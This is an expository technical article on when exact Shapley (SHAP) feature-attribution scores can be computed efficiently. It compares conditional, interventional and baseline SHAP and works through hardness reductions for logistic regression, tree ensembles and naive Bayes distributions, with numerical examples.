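# How the feature distribution determines whether exact Shapley explanations can be computed

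## What a Shapley explanation computes and where the feature distribution enters

A Shapley explanation, or SHAP explanation, divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's input features. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant at 0.8 when the average applicant scores 0.5. The explanation gives each feature (income, age, length of employment) a share of the 0.3 difference, and a share can be negative. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised the rule for this division in 1953 as a way to split joint earnings among players. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used it to bring several explanation methods into one framework, which they named SHAP.

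In the machine-learning version, the players are the features, and each group of features is assigned the model's expected output when only their values are known. The model cannot run on an incomplete input, so computing this expectation requires a probability distribution that specifies which values the missing features might take and how likely each one is. That distribution affects both the scores and whether a computer can calculate them exactly in a reasonable time.

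### The score as an average and as a sum

Let F be a model with n features, and let x be the input whose prediction F(x) we want to explain. A coalition S is a set of features whose values we treat as known. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output given only those values.

Now put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time. When feature i has its turn, the expected output moves from v(S) to v(S ∪ {i}), where S contains the features that came earlier. The SHAP score of feature i is the average of this movement over all n! orderings:

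SHAP(i) = (1/n!) · Σ over orderings of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Many orderings put the same set S ahead of i. If S has k members, they can arrive in k! different orders, and the n − k − 1 features behind i can follow in (n − k − 1)! orders. Grouping the orderings this way turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions:

SHAP(i) = Σ over S without i of [ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

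Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, give both forms and point out that the second needs fewer evaluations of v, though still exponentially many. With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings but only about a million coalitions. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the weights in an equivalent form, 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size k, so the weights for each size add up to 1/n. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two single-feature coalitions have 1/6 each, and the pair has 1/3.

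Along any one ordering, each movement starts where the previous one ended, so together they run from v(∅), the average output, to v(all features), which is the prediction itself. Averaging over orderings keeps that total. The result is the efficiency identity:

SHAP(1) + … + SHAP(n) = F(x) − E[F]

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency together with three other conditions: symmetry (players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score), the null-player condition (a player who never adds anything gets zero) and linearity (the scores of a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the scores). All four conditions are stated in terms of v, which depends on the distribution as well as the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for machine learning, because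 one can build several value functions from the same model, each with its own "unique" Shapley values.

### Three ways to fill in the unknown features

Conditional SHAP uses v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. Knowing these features can change the probability distribution of the others. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2022) use this definition, from Lundberg and Lee, in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*.

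Interventional SHAP fixes the known features at their values in x and draws the unknown ones from their joint distribution, without conditioning on the known values: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]. The unknown features keep their correlations with each other but are drawn independently of the known ones.

Baseline SHAP needs no distribution. It replaces the features outside S with their values in a single reference input x′, so v(S) = F(x_S, x′_rest) and the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). Interventional SHAP averages baseline SHAP over randomly drawn references, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi named it "random baseline" Shapley. In practice, the references are often the rows of a fixed background dataset, as in *QuadraSHAP* (2026).

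If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the unknown ones, so conditional and interventional SHAP coincide. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the two usually differ for real data. Some authors write "observational" for conditional and "marginal" for interventional. *Verified SHAP* treats the marginal version as the standard one, whereas most earlier work on complexity concerns the conditional version, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other.

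### A model with two features

Let F = X1, so the model returns its first feature and ignores the second. Both features are binary, each equals 1 half the time, and the input is (1,1). The prediction is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features. In the dependent case in the table, P(X1=1 | X2=1) = 0.9.

| | Independent features | Dependent, conditional | Dependent, interventional |
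|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v({X1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({X2}) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| v({X1, X2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP(X1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SHAP(X2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The scores depend on v({X2}). Under independence, knowing X2 doesn't change the expected output, so X1 gets the full 0.5 in either order. Under dependence, conditional SHAP treats X2 = 1 as evidence about X1. If X2 is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and X1 adds the remaining 0.1. If X1 is revealed first, it adds 0.5 and X2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives X1 a score of (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and X2 a score of (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. Interventional SHAP ignores this dependence, so its scores stay at 0.5 and 0. Baseline SHAP gives 1 and 0 with reference (0,0), and 0 and 0 with reference (1,0), because the model already outputs 1 at that reference.

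So a feature that the model never uses can receive 40 percent of the credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the same example with perfect correlation, where conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25. They conclude that the interventional version is the right one, because an algorithm's inputs cause its output and setting one input directly leaves the others unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi also found the effect on real data from 442 patients. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten variables, yet conditional SHAP gave the other seven non-zero scores. An auditor checking whether a model uses a protected attribute could easily conclude from such scores that it does when it doesn't.

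A weakness of the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. With perfectly correlated features, its v({X2}) includes the model's output at (0,1) in the average, even though that input has probability zero. Conditional SHAP keeps to realistic inputs (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), but it requires estimating the conditional expectations. The choice probably depends on the purpose of the explanation. X2 should get zero if the purpose is to show what the model's code does with it, but not if the purpose is to show what X2 reveals about the prediction.

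### One expectation, and the sum over coalitions

A SHAP score is a nested sum. The inner sum computes v(S) for one coalition S by averaging F over every way of filling in the unknown features. The outer sum combines v(S) across all 2^n coalitions of features.

Either sum may have a shortcut. For F = X1, the inner sum is the probability that X1 = 1 given the known values, which can be computed quickly for many distributions. If the features are independent, the outer sum is also easy, because adding X1 to any coalition changes the expected value by the same amount, 1 − 0.5, so the score is 0.5 however many features there are. If the features are dependent, each term may still be quick to compute, but each coalition of the other features may shift the probability that X1 = 1 by a different amount. With 31 features, the outer sum then has to average over 2^30 such coalitions, about a billion.

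A sum can therefore be hard to compute even when each of its terms is easy. The simplest example is a dataset used as its own distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues remark in the 2021 preprint of their paper that one pass over the rows gives the expected output of any model, but they prove that exact SHAP scores are intractable for this distribution. They found the same difference in difficulty for naive Bayes distributions, where one parent feature influences all the others.

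Even the inner sum alone can be intractable. A Bayesian network describes a distribution by a graph in which each feature depends directly on a few parents. Companeetz and colleagues note that computing probabilities exactly in such a network is intractable in general, so they use restricted networks such as polytrees, whose links form no loops even if we ignore their direction. Sampling orderings at random gives an estimate without computing the full outer sum, but it still requires v(S), at least approximately, for each coalition that the sampled orderings produce.

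### Polynomial time, hardness and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while an algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need about 1.3 × 10^30, too many to run in practice. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it exactly.

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with a solution that is quick to check. One example is number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 4, 5, 6 can be, since 3 + 6 = 4 + 5. Checking a proposed split takes a little addition, but every known method for finding one in a long list of large numbers takes exponential work in the worst case. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching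 counting problems, such as how many subsets of the list add up to half the total. For 3, 4, 5, 6 there are two. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and #P-hard if it would do the same for every problem in #P. Problems of either kind have no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have none. The conjecture is unproved, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes it as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, so particular models and datasets may still be easy.

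Hardness proofs use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time method for solving A that may use an oracle for B, a hypothetical subroutine that solves any instance of B in one step. A is therefore tractable whenever B is, which means that B must be hard if A is hard. For example, by the efficiency identity, one can use an oracle for SHAP scores to compute a model's average output, E[F], by subtracting the sum of all n scores from F(x). Computing E[F] thus reduces to computing SHAP scores, so the scores are hard to compute wherever the average is.

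NP is a class of yes-or-no problems, but SHAP scores are numbers, so Van den Broeck and colleagues define two versions of the problem. One is to compute the scores of all the features, and the other is to decide whether the score of one feature exceeds a given threshold. They assume throughout that evaluating F on a complete input takes polynomial time.

### What counts as the size of the input

"Polynomial" means polynomial in something. Marzouk and colleagues measure the running time against the size of the model, the size of the distribution and the number of features. The size of a distribution is the length of its written description, and that differs a good deal from one kind to another. For 100 binary features:

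| Distribution | What one writes down | How much for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Product (independent features) | The probability that each feature equals 1 | 100 numbers |
| Naive Bayes | The parent's probability, and a conditional table with two entries for each other feature | 199 numbers |
| Markov chain, each feature depending on the one before | A starting probability and a transition matrix for each step | 199 numbers |
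| Hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved chain emits the features | Starting probabilities, a transition matrix and an emission matrix | 29 numbers, with 5 hidden states and the same matrices at every step |
| Empirical (a dataset) | The rows themselves, each with probability 1/m | 100,000 entries for m = 1,000 rows |
| Arbitrary | The probability of every possible input | About 1.3 × 10^30 numbers |

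The last row shows why it matters how the distribution is described. Suppose it is given as the full table of 2^n probabilities. In a brute-force calculation of the scores, each feature is either known, unknown with value 0, or unknown with value 1, which makes 3^n combinations. That is less than the square of the table's length, so if the model is quick to evaluate, brute force takes time polynomial in the size of the table. The problem is then formally tractable, even though the algorithm is useless in practice. A naive Bayes distribution over the same 100 features takes only 199 numbers to describe, and an algorithm whose running time must be polynomial in the length of that description cannot visit 2^100 coalitions one by one.

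## Independent features

If the features are independent, an algorithm can compute the sum over coalitions without going through them one by one. Independent features follow a product distribution, which for n binary features is specified by n probabilities, p_1 to p_n. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that for any model F, computing SHAP scores and computing the average output E[F] under product distributions can each be reduced to the other in polynomial time.

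By the efficiency identity, the Shapley scores sum to the model's prediction minus its average prediction, so an algorithm for the scores also gives the average. More surprisingly, an oracle for averages is enough to compute the scores, even though they involve 2^n coalitions.

### Recovering the coalition sums from averages

Suppose all features are binary, with values labeled so that the input x is (1, 1, …, 1). Let X0 be the feature whose score we want, and X1 to Xn the others. Let F1 be the model with X0 fixed at 1, and F0 the model with X0 fixed at 0. Before X0 joins a coalition S, the expected output is p_0 · E[F1 | S] + (1 − p_0) · E[F0 | S], where p_0 is the probability that X0 = 1 and conditioning on S means that the features in S equal 1. After X0 joins, the expected output is E[F1 | S], so the change is (1 − p_0) · (E[F1 | S] − E[F0 | S]).

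The Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size, so we need only the total for each size. For a function G of X1 to Xn, let v_k be the sum of E[G | S] over all coalitions S with k members. Then

SHAP(X0) = (1 − p_0) · Σ over k from 0 to n of [ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ] · [ v_k(F1) − v_k(F0) ]

This formula has only n + 1 terms, but a single v_k can still cover exponentially many coalitions. To get around that, Van den Broeck and colleagues change the distribution. They pick a number z > 0, shift every probability from p_j to (p_j + z)/(1 + z), and write E_z[G] for the average of G under the shifted probabilities. The totals then satisfy

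Σ over k from 0 to n of z^k · v_k = (1 + z)^n · E_z[G]

Their proof exchanges two sums, but coin tosses also prove the identity. For each feature, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability z/(1 + z). If it lands heads, we set the feature to 1. If it lands tails, we draw the feature from its original distribution. The feature then equals 1 with probability z/(1 + z) + p_j/(1 + z), which is the shifted probability. The features whose coins land heads form a random coalition S, and each coalition of size k comes up with probability z^k/(1 + z)^n. Averaging G over all the tosses and draws therefore gives E_z[G] as a sum of E[G | S] with those weights, and multiplying by (1 + z)^n gives the identity. Independence lets us draw the tails features without regard to the features set to 1. With dependent features, those known values would change the draw, and the equivalence fails for naive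 Bayes distributions and for datasets.

The left side of the identity is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the unknown v_k. Each query to the oracle gives the polynomial's value at one z, so querying n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations with a unique solution. Solving them takes on the order of n³ steps. The oracle for F also works for F1 and F0, because setting p_0 to 1 or 0 fixes X0. A model with 31 features therefore requires 62 queries instead of a sum over 2^30 coalitions.

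Suppose G = X1 AND X2, and each feature is 1 with probability 1/2. With neither feature known, G averages 1/4, so v_0 = 1/4. Knowing that one feature is 1 raises the average to 1/2, and there are two such coalitions, so v_1 = 1. Knowing that both are 1 gives v_2 = 1, so the left side is 1/4 + z + z². On the right side, E_z[G] is the square of (1/2 + z)/(1 + z), and multiplying it by (1 + z)² gives (1/2 + z)², which is also 1/4 + z + z². An algorithm that can only query averages can multiply them by (1 + z)² to get 9/4, 25/4 and 49/4 at z = 1, 2 and 3. The only quadratic through those points has the coefficients 1/4, 1 and 1, which are v_0, v_1 and v_2.

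For example, let F = X0 AND X1 AND X2 with p_0 = 1/2. Then F1 is the function G above and F0 is always 0. With the three-feature weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the score of X0 is 1/2 · (1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 7/24. The other two features get the same score by symmetry. The three scores add up to 7/8, which is the prediction (1) minus the average prediction (1/8).

Features with more than two values reduce to the binary case. A coalition can only fix a feature at its value in x, so the only relevant distinction is between that value and all others. Suppose a colour is red, green or blue with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the colour in x is red. Shifting the probability of red to q means dividing the remaining 1 − q between green and blue in their original ratio of 3 to 2.

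The Shapley weights are used only in the last step, so the same totals can be used to compute other scores that weight coalitions by size. The Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, needs only the query at z = 1, where the left side is the sum of the v_k. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) proves a related reduction to expected values for a family of such scores whose weights can be computed in polynomial time. Asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orderings that a causal graph allows, also reuse the independent case.

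The reduction requires averages of the same model under many different product distributions, so a method for computing the average under only one, such as the uniform distribution, is not enough.

### Which models are easy and which are hard

Researchers had already established how hard it is to compute averages for many kinds of model, and because of the equivalence, those results also apply to SHAP scores. Most of the entries below come from Van den Broeck and colleagues. A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of features or their negations, and a DNF formula swaps AND and OR.

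| Model | Exact SHAP scores, independent features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial time | The average output is the output at the average input |
| Decision or regression tree | Polynomial time | Each input reaches one leaf, so the average is the sum of leaf values times their probabilities |
| Sum or average of trees | Polynomial time | The average of a sum is the sum of the averages |
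| Deterministic decomposable circuit | Polynomial time | Probabilities add at OR gates and multiply at AND gates |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard | Its average can count number partitions |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard | A single unit is a logistic regression |
| Trees that classify by majority vote | #P-hard | The vote can encode any CNF formula |
| General CNF or DNF formula | #P-hard | Its average counts the satisfying inputs |

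When features are independent, the difficulty of computing exact Shapley explanations depends only on the model. The computation is easy for a decision tree whatever the feature probabilities are, but hard for logistic regression even when every input is equally likely.

The circuits in the fourth row build a yes-or-no model from AND, OR and NOT gates under two restrictions. The inputs of an AND gate share no features (decomposable), and at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time (deterministic). X1 OR X2 violates the second restriction, but X1 OR (NOT X1 AND X2) computes the same function and satisfies both. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give an algorithm for these circuits that needs no interpolation. It computes the list v_0, v_1, … for every gate from the bottom up. At an OR gate it adds the input lists, after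 padding the circuit so that both inputs cover the same features. At an AND gate it multiplies them like polynomials. In the earlier example, X1 and X2 each have the list (1/2, 1), which stands for 1/2 + z, and the AND gate again produces (1/2 + z)². Arenas and colleagues also prove that dropping either restriction makes the problem #P-hard.

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum, as linear regression does, and passes it through the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The hardness proof uses the number-partitioning problem. For the earlier list 3, 4, 5, 6, with a half-total of 9, each feature indicates whether its number is in a subset. Each feature's weight is 12 times its number (36, 48, 60 and 72), and the constant term is −114. The output is then within 0.003 of 1 if the chosen numbers add up to 10 or more, and within 0.003 of 0 if they add up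 to 9 or less.

The 16 subsets form eight pairs, each made up of a subset and its complement. In seven pairs, one total is above 9 and the other below, so the two outputs add up to about 1. The remaining pair splits the list equally, so both totals are 9 and the outputs add up to about 0. The average output over all 16 subsets is therefore about 7/16. This is 1/16 less than 1/2, and multiplying that difference by 32 gives the number of solutions, two. With large enough weights, the same calculation works for any list, so an oracle for the average output of a logistic regression can count number partitions.

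### Sums and votes

The table separates sums of trees from votes among trees because of a 2024 correction. Van den Broeck and colleagues had listed random forests as easy, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* that this covers only regression, because forests that classify usually take a vote among their trees instead of summing them.

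The proof turns a CNF formula with t clauses into a forest of 2t − 1 trees. One tree per clause votes 1 if the input satisfies that clause, and the other t − 1 trees always vote 0. A majority for 1 therefore requires all t clause trees to vote 1, so the forest computes the formula. For example, in (x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (x1 or x2 or x3), each clause rules out a different one of the eight inputs, so the five-tree forest accepts five inputs and has an average output of 5/8. Computing that average amounts to counting the formula's solutions, which is #P-hard in general. The result extends to weighted votes and to boosted trees used as classifiers. Explaining the summed tree outputs before the vote avoids this problem and is easy, but it answers a slightly different question.

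The running time also depends on the number of trees in the ensemble. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed number of trees k, but its exponent grows with k, and a hardness result makes it unlikely that any other algorithm can avoid this growth.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same divide in generalized additive models, which apply a function f_i to each feature and add the results, weighted by coefficients β_i. If the model outputs the sum itself, the score of feature i is β_i times the difference between f_i(x_i) and the average of f_i, so we only have to average functions of one feature. If the model outputs only whether the sum is at least zero, computing the scores is #P-complete. When each feature has only a few possible values, even this version becomes tractable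 for coefficients of limited precision, so the hardness there depends on coefficients with many digits, as the logistic regression proof depends on large weights.

Even averaging a function of one feature can be hard. If f_i is a neural network whose input can be any q-bit number, there are 2^q inputs to average over. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing the scores is then #P-complete, even when the model outputs just the sum of the f_i.

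### Approximate scores and rankings

The equivalence holds for exact computation but not for every kind of approximation. For DNF formulas, a fast randomized algorithm can estimate the average output to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues prove, under standard complexity assumptions, that no such algorithm exists for the SHAP scores, even if the formula has no negations and at most two features per term. This is likely because a score is a difference between averages, and a small percentage error in each average can exceed that difference. Random sampling is enough, however, to estimate a score to within a fixed absolute error.

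*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) uses the equivalence to explain rankings. Suppose the rows of a table are ranked by a weighted sum of its columns, and we want to know how much each weight contributed to the order. The weights are the players, with independent distributions over their alternative values, and the payoff is higher the closer the new ranking is to the original. By the equivalence, computing the expected distance between the two rankings is enough to find each weight's Shapley value.

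The difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of rows that swap places, so its expected value is the sum of each pair's swap probability. Standke and colleagues compute these probabilities in polynomial time if the numbers in the table and the weights are small integers, and prove the problem #P-hard if these numbers can have many digits. If the distance is instead the largest displacement of any row, the expected value is no longer a sum over pairs, and they prove the problem hard even for small integers.

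### When the probabilities are uncertain

So far the probabilities p_1 to p_n have been known exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) allow each probability to lie anywhere in an interval and ask what range of scores a feature can then have. They call this range the feature's SHAP interval.

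Their example is a classifier with three binary features, x, y and z, that accepts an input if at most one of them is 1. For the input (0,0,0), the score of z is

SHAP(z) = (1/6) · p_z · (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)

If p_x = p_y = 1/2 and p_z = 3/4, z scores 0.25 and the other two score 0.1875 each. If p_z drops to 1/4, z scores about 0.08 and the other two about 0.15 each. z goes from the highest score to the lowest even though the model and the input are the same.

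For binary features and a product distribution, the score is always a polynomial in which no probability appears squared. If all but one of the probabilities are fixed, the score is linear in the remaining one, so it is highest at one end of that probability's interval and lowest at the other. The extremes over the whole region therefore lie at its corners, where every probability is at an end of its interval. Which end gives the higher score can depend on the other probabilities. In the example, raising p_x raises the score of z if p_y is below 3/4 and lowers it if p_y is above 3/4. With n uncertain probabilities, there are 2^n corners to consider.

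Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold somewhere in the region is NP-complete even for decision trees, so there is probably no general shortcut. This holds even though the score at any single corner can be computed in polynomial time. They reduce from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph. Each node becomes a feature whose probability can range from 0 to 1, and a probability of 0 puts the node in the set. They build the tree so that the score drops sharply for every untouched edge and slightly for every node added, so the highest score corresponds to the smallest cover.

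Two related questions about decision trees are also NP-complete: whether a score can be positive under some allowed distributions and negative under others, and whether it can be zero. Deciding whether one feature scores at least as high as another throughout the region is coNP-complete, meaning that the "no" answers are the ones that are quick to check. Tractability therefore depends on the model alone only if the marginals are known. A decision tree's scores are easy to compute for any one product distribution, but finding their range over a region of such distributions is hard.

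When there are few features, one can check every corner. Cifuentes and colleagues did this for a decision tree trained on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records and eight features, each of which they reduced to two values. For each probability, they took the median of estimates from five random samples and allowed one standard deviation on either side. They checked all 256 resulting corners for 20 randomly chosen inputs.

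For one of these inputs, with samples of 0.4 percent of the data, ocean proximity and median income were the two most important features at all 256 corners, and median income ranked first at 4 of them. With samples of 6.4 percent, ocean proximity always ranked first. For 10 of the 20 inputs, however, the full ranking still depended on the probabilities with samples of 12.8 percent. The experiment is small, and Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect these features to be independent. Latitude and longitude clearly aren't, because the state runs from northwest to southeast.

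Intervals are easier to compute if the uncertainty is in the model's outputs. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the feature distribution and the tree's structure fixed and ask how the scores would change if a few more training examples with unknown labels were added. A leaf with 20 positive examples out of 60 has the value 1/3, and one more example would change it to 20/61 or 21/61. For a given assignment of new examples to leaves, each SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf values, with weights that do not depend on those values, so each leaf can take its own best or worst value independently. Zhu and colleagues show that the intervals remain efficient to compute even if only the total number of new examples is known, and not which leaves they fall in.

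## Naive Bayes features, where even a one-feature model is hard to explain

In a naive Bayes distribution, one parent feature X0 influences all the others, X1 to Xn, which are independent of each other once X0 is known. A typical example is a disease (X0) and the tests for it (X1 to Xn). Across the whole population, the test results are correlated because sick patients tend to test positive on several tests. Among sick patients alone, or healthy patients alone, knowing one result doesn't help predict another.

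Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are hard to compute under a naive Bayes distribution even for the model F = X0, which returns the parent's value and ignores the other features. Given a naive Bayes distribution over binary features and a threshold t, they show that it is NP-hard to decide whether SHAP(X0) is greater than t for the input (1, 1, …, 1). If the features were independent, the score would be 1 − p_0, where p_0 is the probability that X0 = 1. With independent features, one could avoid hardness by choosing a simple enough model, but here the model already uses only one feature.

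### A disease and three tests

Suppose X0 = 1 means that a patient has a disease, and half of all patients have it. There are three tests. A positive result is 2 times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one on the first test, 3 times as likely on the second, and 5 times as likely on the third. (The rates could be 80 and 40 percent for the first test, 90 and 30 for the second, and 50 and 10 for the third.) The patient in question has the disease and tested positive on all three.

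The odds of disease start at 1, and by Bayes' rule each known positive result multiplies them by that test's likelihood ratio. Odds of r correspond to a posterior probability of r/(1 + r), which is v(S) for any coalition S of tests. When X0 joins the coalition, the expected output becomes 1, so X0 adds 1 minus the posterior.

| Known tests | Odds | Posterior | Added by X0 | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
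| None | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| X2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| X1, X2 | 6 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1/12 |
| X1, X3 | 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/12 |
| X2, X3 | 15 | 15/16 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 30 | 30/31 | 1/31 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum gives SHAP(X0) ≈ 0.220. The same posteriors give scores of about 0.059, 0.092 and 0.128 for the three tests, and all four scores add up to 0.5, the prediction minus the average prediction. The tests therefore get more than half of the credit, even though the model ignores them. As in the earlier two-feature example, interventional SHAP would give X0 the full 0.5 whatever the ratios are, so only conditional SHAP is hard to compute here.

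All eight posteriors are different. This always happens when the starting odds are 1 and the ratios are different primes, because no two sets of primes have the same product. So n such tests produce 2^n different posteriors. The thirtieth prime is 113, so 30 tests can produce more than a billion different posteriors even when no ratio is larger than 113.

### Adding odds and adding probabilities

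A sum can have a billion different terms and still be easy. If v(S) were the odds of disease instead of the probability, we could get the totals for each coalition size by multiplying one factor per test:

(1 + 2z)(1 + 3z)(1 + 5z) = 1 + 10z + 31z² + 30z³

The coefficient of z² is 31, the sum of the odds 6, 10 and 15 for the three pairs of tests. For 30 tests, computing such a sum takes 30 short multiplications. The log-odds are even easier to work with, because each test adds the same amount to them whichever tests are already known. The difficulty comes from converting odds into probabilities. The posterior is σ(log-odds), where σ is the function used in logistic regression, and σ of a sum doesn't split into a separate factor or term for each test.

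Some authors avoid the conversion by explaining the log-odds. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) studies a classifier that predicts an unobserved class from the other features. Its log-odds are a sum of one term per feature, and the paper derives each feature's Shapley value as its term minus that term's average. Computing all the Shapley values takes time proportional to the total number of values the features can take. For each feature, the formula subtracts the same constant for every individual, so distances between individuals are the same whether they are computed from log-odds contributions or from Shapley values, as *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) finds.

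This result would be consistent with the hardness theorem even without the change of output. Lemaire and colleagues define v(S) as a conditional expectation, but their formula averages each unknown feature over its overall distribution, regardless of the known features, so it computes interventional SHAP. With conditional SHAP, a known positive test would raise the probability of disease and therefore the expected log-odds contribution of every unknown test, so the sum over coalitions would again involve the posterior.

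Shapley scores are hard to compute for a naive Bayes classifier that outputs a probability, even when the features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that such a classifier is equivalent to a logistic regression, for which computing the scores is #P-hard, so the problem is also #P-hard for naive Bayes.

### The reduction from number partitioning

The hardness proof for F = X0 also uses σ to encode number partitioning. For a list k_1, …, k_n with total 2c, the reduction creates one test for each number, with ratio e^(m·k_i), and sets the starting odds of disease to e^(−m(c + 1/2)), where m is a large constant. Once the tests in S are known, the log-odds of disease are

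m · (sum of the numbers in S − c − 1/2)

For large m, the posterior is therefore close to 1 if the numbers in S add up to more than c, and close to 0 if they add up to c or less.

As in the logistic regression proof, we pair each coalition with its complement. The two posteriors add up to about 0 if both sums equal c (a balanced split) and to about 1 otherwise. The two coalitions also have the same Shapley weight, because swapping k and n − k does not change k!(n − k)!.

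The weights add up to 1, so if the list has no balanced split, the weighted average of the posteriors is about 1/2. SHAP(X0) is 1 minus that average, so it is also about 1/2. Each balanced subset raises the score by half its weight. The reduction uses a threshold of (1 + ε)/2, where ε is no larger than the smallest Shapley weight, and an m large enough that the approximation error cannot move the score across the threshold.

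For the earlier list 3, 4, 5, 6, we have c = 9, and m = 12 is large enough. The ratios are e^36, e^48, e^60 and e^72, and the starting odds are e^(−114). These exponents are the weights and the constant term of the earlier logistic regression.

| Subset and complement | Sums | Posteriors | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / all four | 0 and 18 | 0 and 1 | 1/5 |
| One number / the other three (four such pairs) | 3 to 6 and 12 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 1/20 |
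| {3, 4} / {5, 6} | 7 and 11 | 0 and 1 | 1/30 |
| {3, 5} / {4, 6} | 8 and 10 | 0 and 0.998 | 1/30 |
| {3, 6} / {4, 5} | 9 and 9 | 0.002 and 0.002 | 1/30 |

The score is about 0.533. For the list 3, 4, 5, 8, which has no balanced split, the same construction gives 0.500. The threshold (1 + 1/30)/2 ≈ 0.517 lies between the two scores, so an oracle for the threshold question can tell the two lists apart.

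The gap between the two cases shrinks quickly as the list grows. With 30 numbers, a balanced split into two halves of 15 raises the score by only about 2 × 10^(−10).

### NP-hard or #P-hard

Later papers disagree about what the theorem established. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) describes the naive Bayes case as #P-hard, as do Companeetz and colleagues. Marzouk and colleagues describe it as NP-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues state NP-hardness for the threshold question in both their 2021 conference version and their 2022 journal version.

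A small addition to the proof can justify the stronger description. In the example, both balanced subsets have two members, so both have weight 1/30. Each raises the score by 1/60, so dividing the excess over 1/2 (about 0.033) by 1/60 gives two, the number of balanced subsets. In general, balanced subsets can have different sizes and weights, so we can't tell from the excess how many there are.

We can force the sizes to be equal by replacing each k_i with two numbers, L·3^i + k_i and L·3^i, where L is larger than the total of the original list. A balanced split of the new list must put one member of each pair on each side. Every balanced subset therefore has exactly n of the 2n members, and each one corresponds to a balanced subset of the original list. We can then recover the number of balanced subsets from the score. An oracle for the threshold question is enough, since a binary search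 over thresholds finds as many digits of the score as we need to recover the count. Counting balanced subsets is #P-hard, so computing the score is too, at least if the ratios can be as large as the reduction needs.

### How long the probabilities are

Those ratios are very large. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers in the list are large. When they are small, an algorithm can go through the list and record every total that some subset reaches. For 30 numbers of up to 1,000 each, that record has at most 30,001 entries. A hard list of 30 numbers would contain numbers of around a billion. The reduction would then need m to be about 46, and a test for the number one billion would have a ratio of e^(46 billion). In binary, this ratio has about 66 billion digits, while the exponent has only 36.

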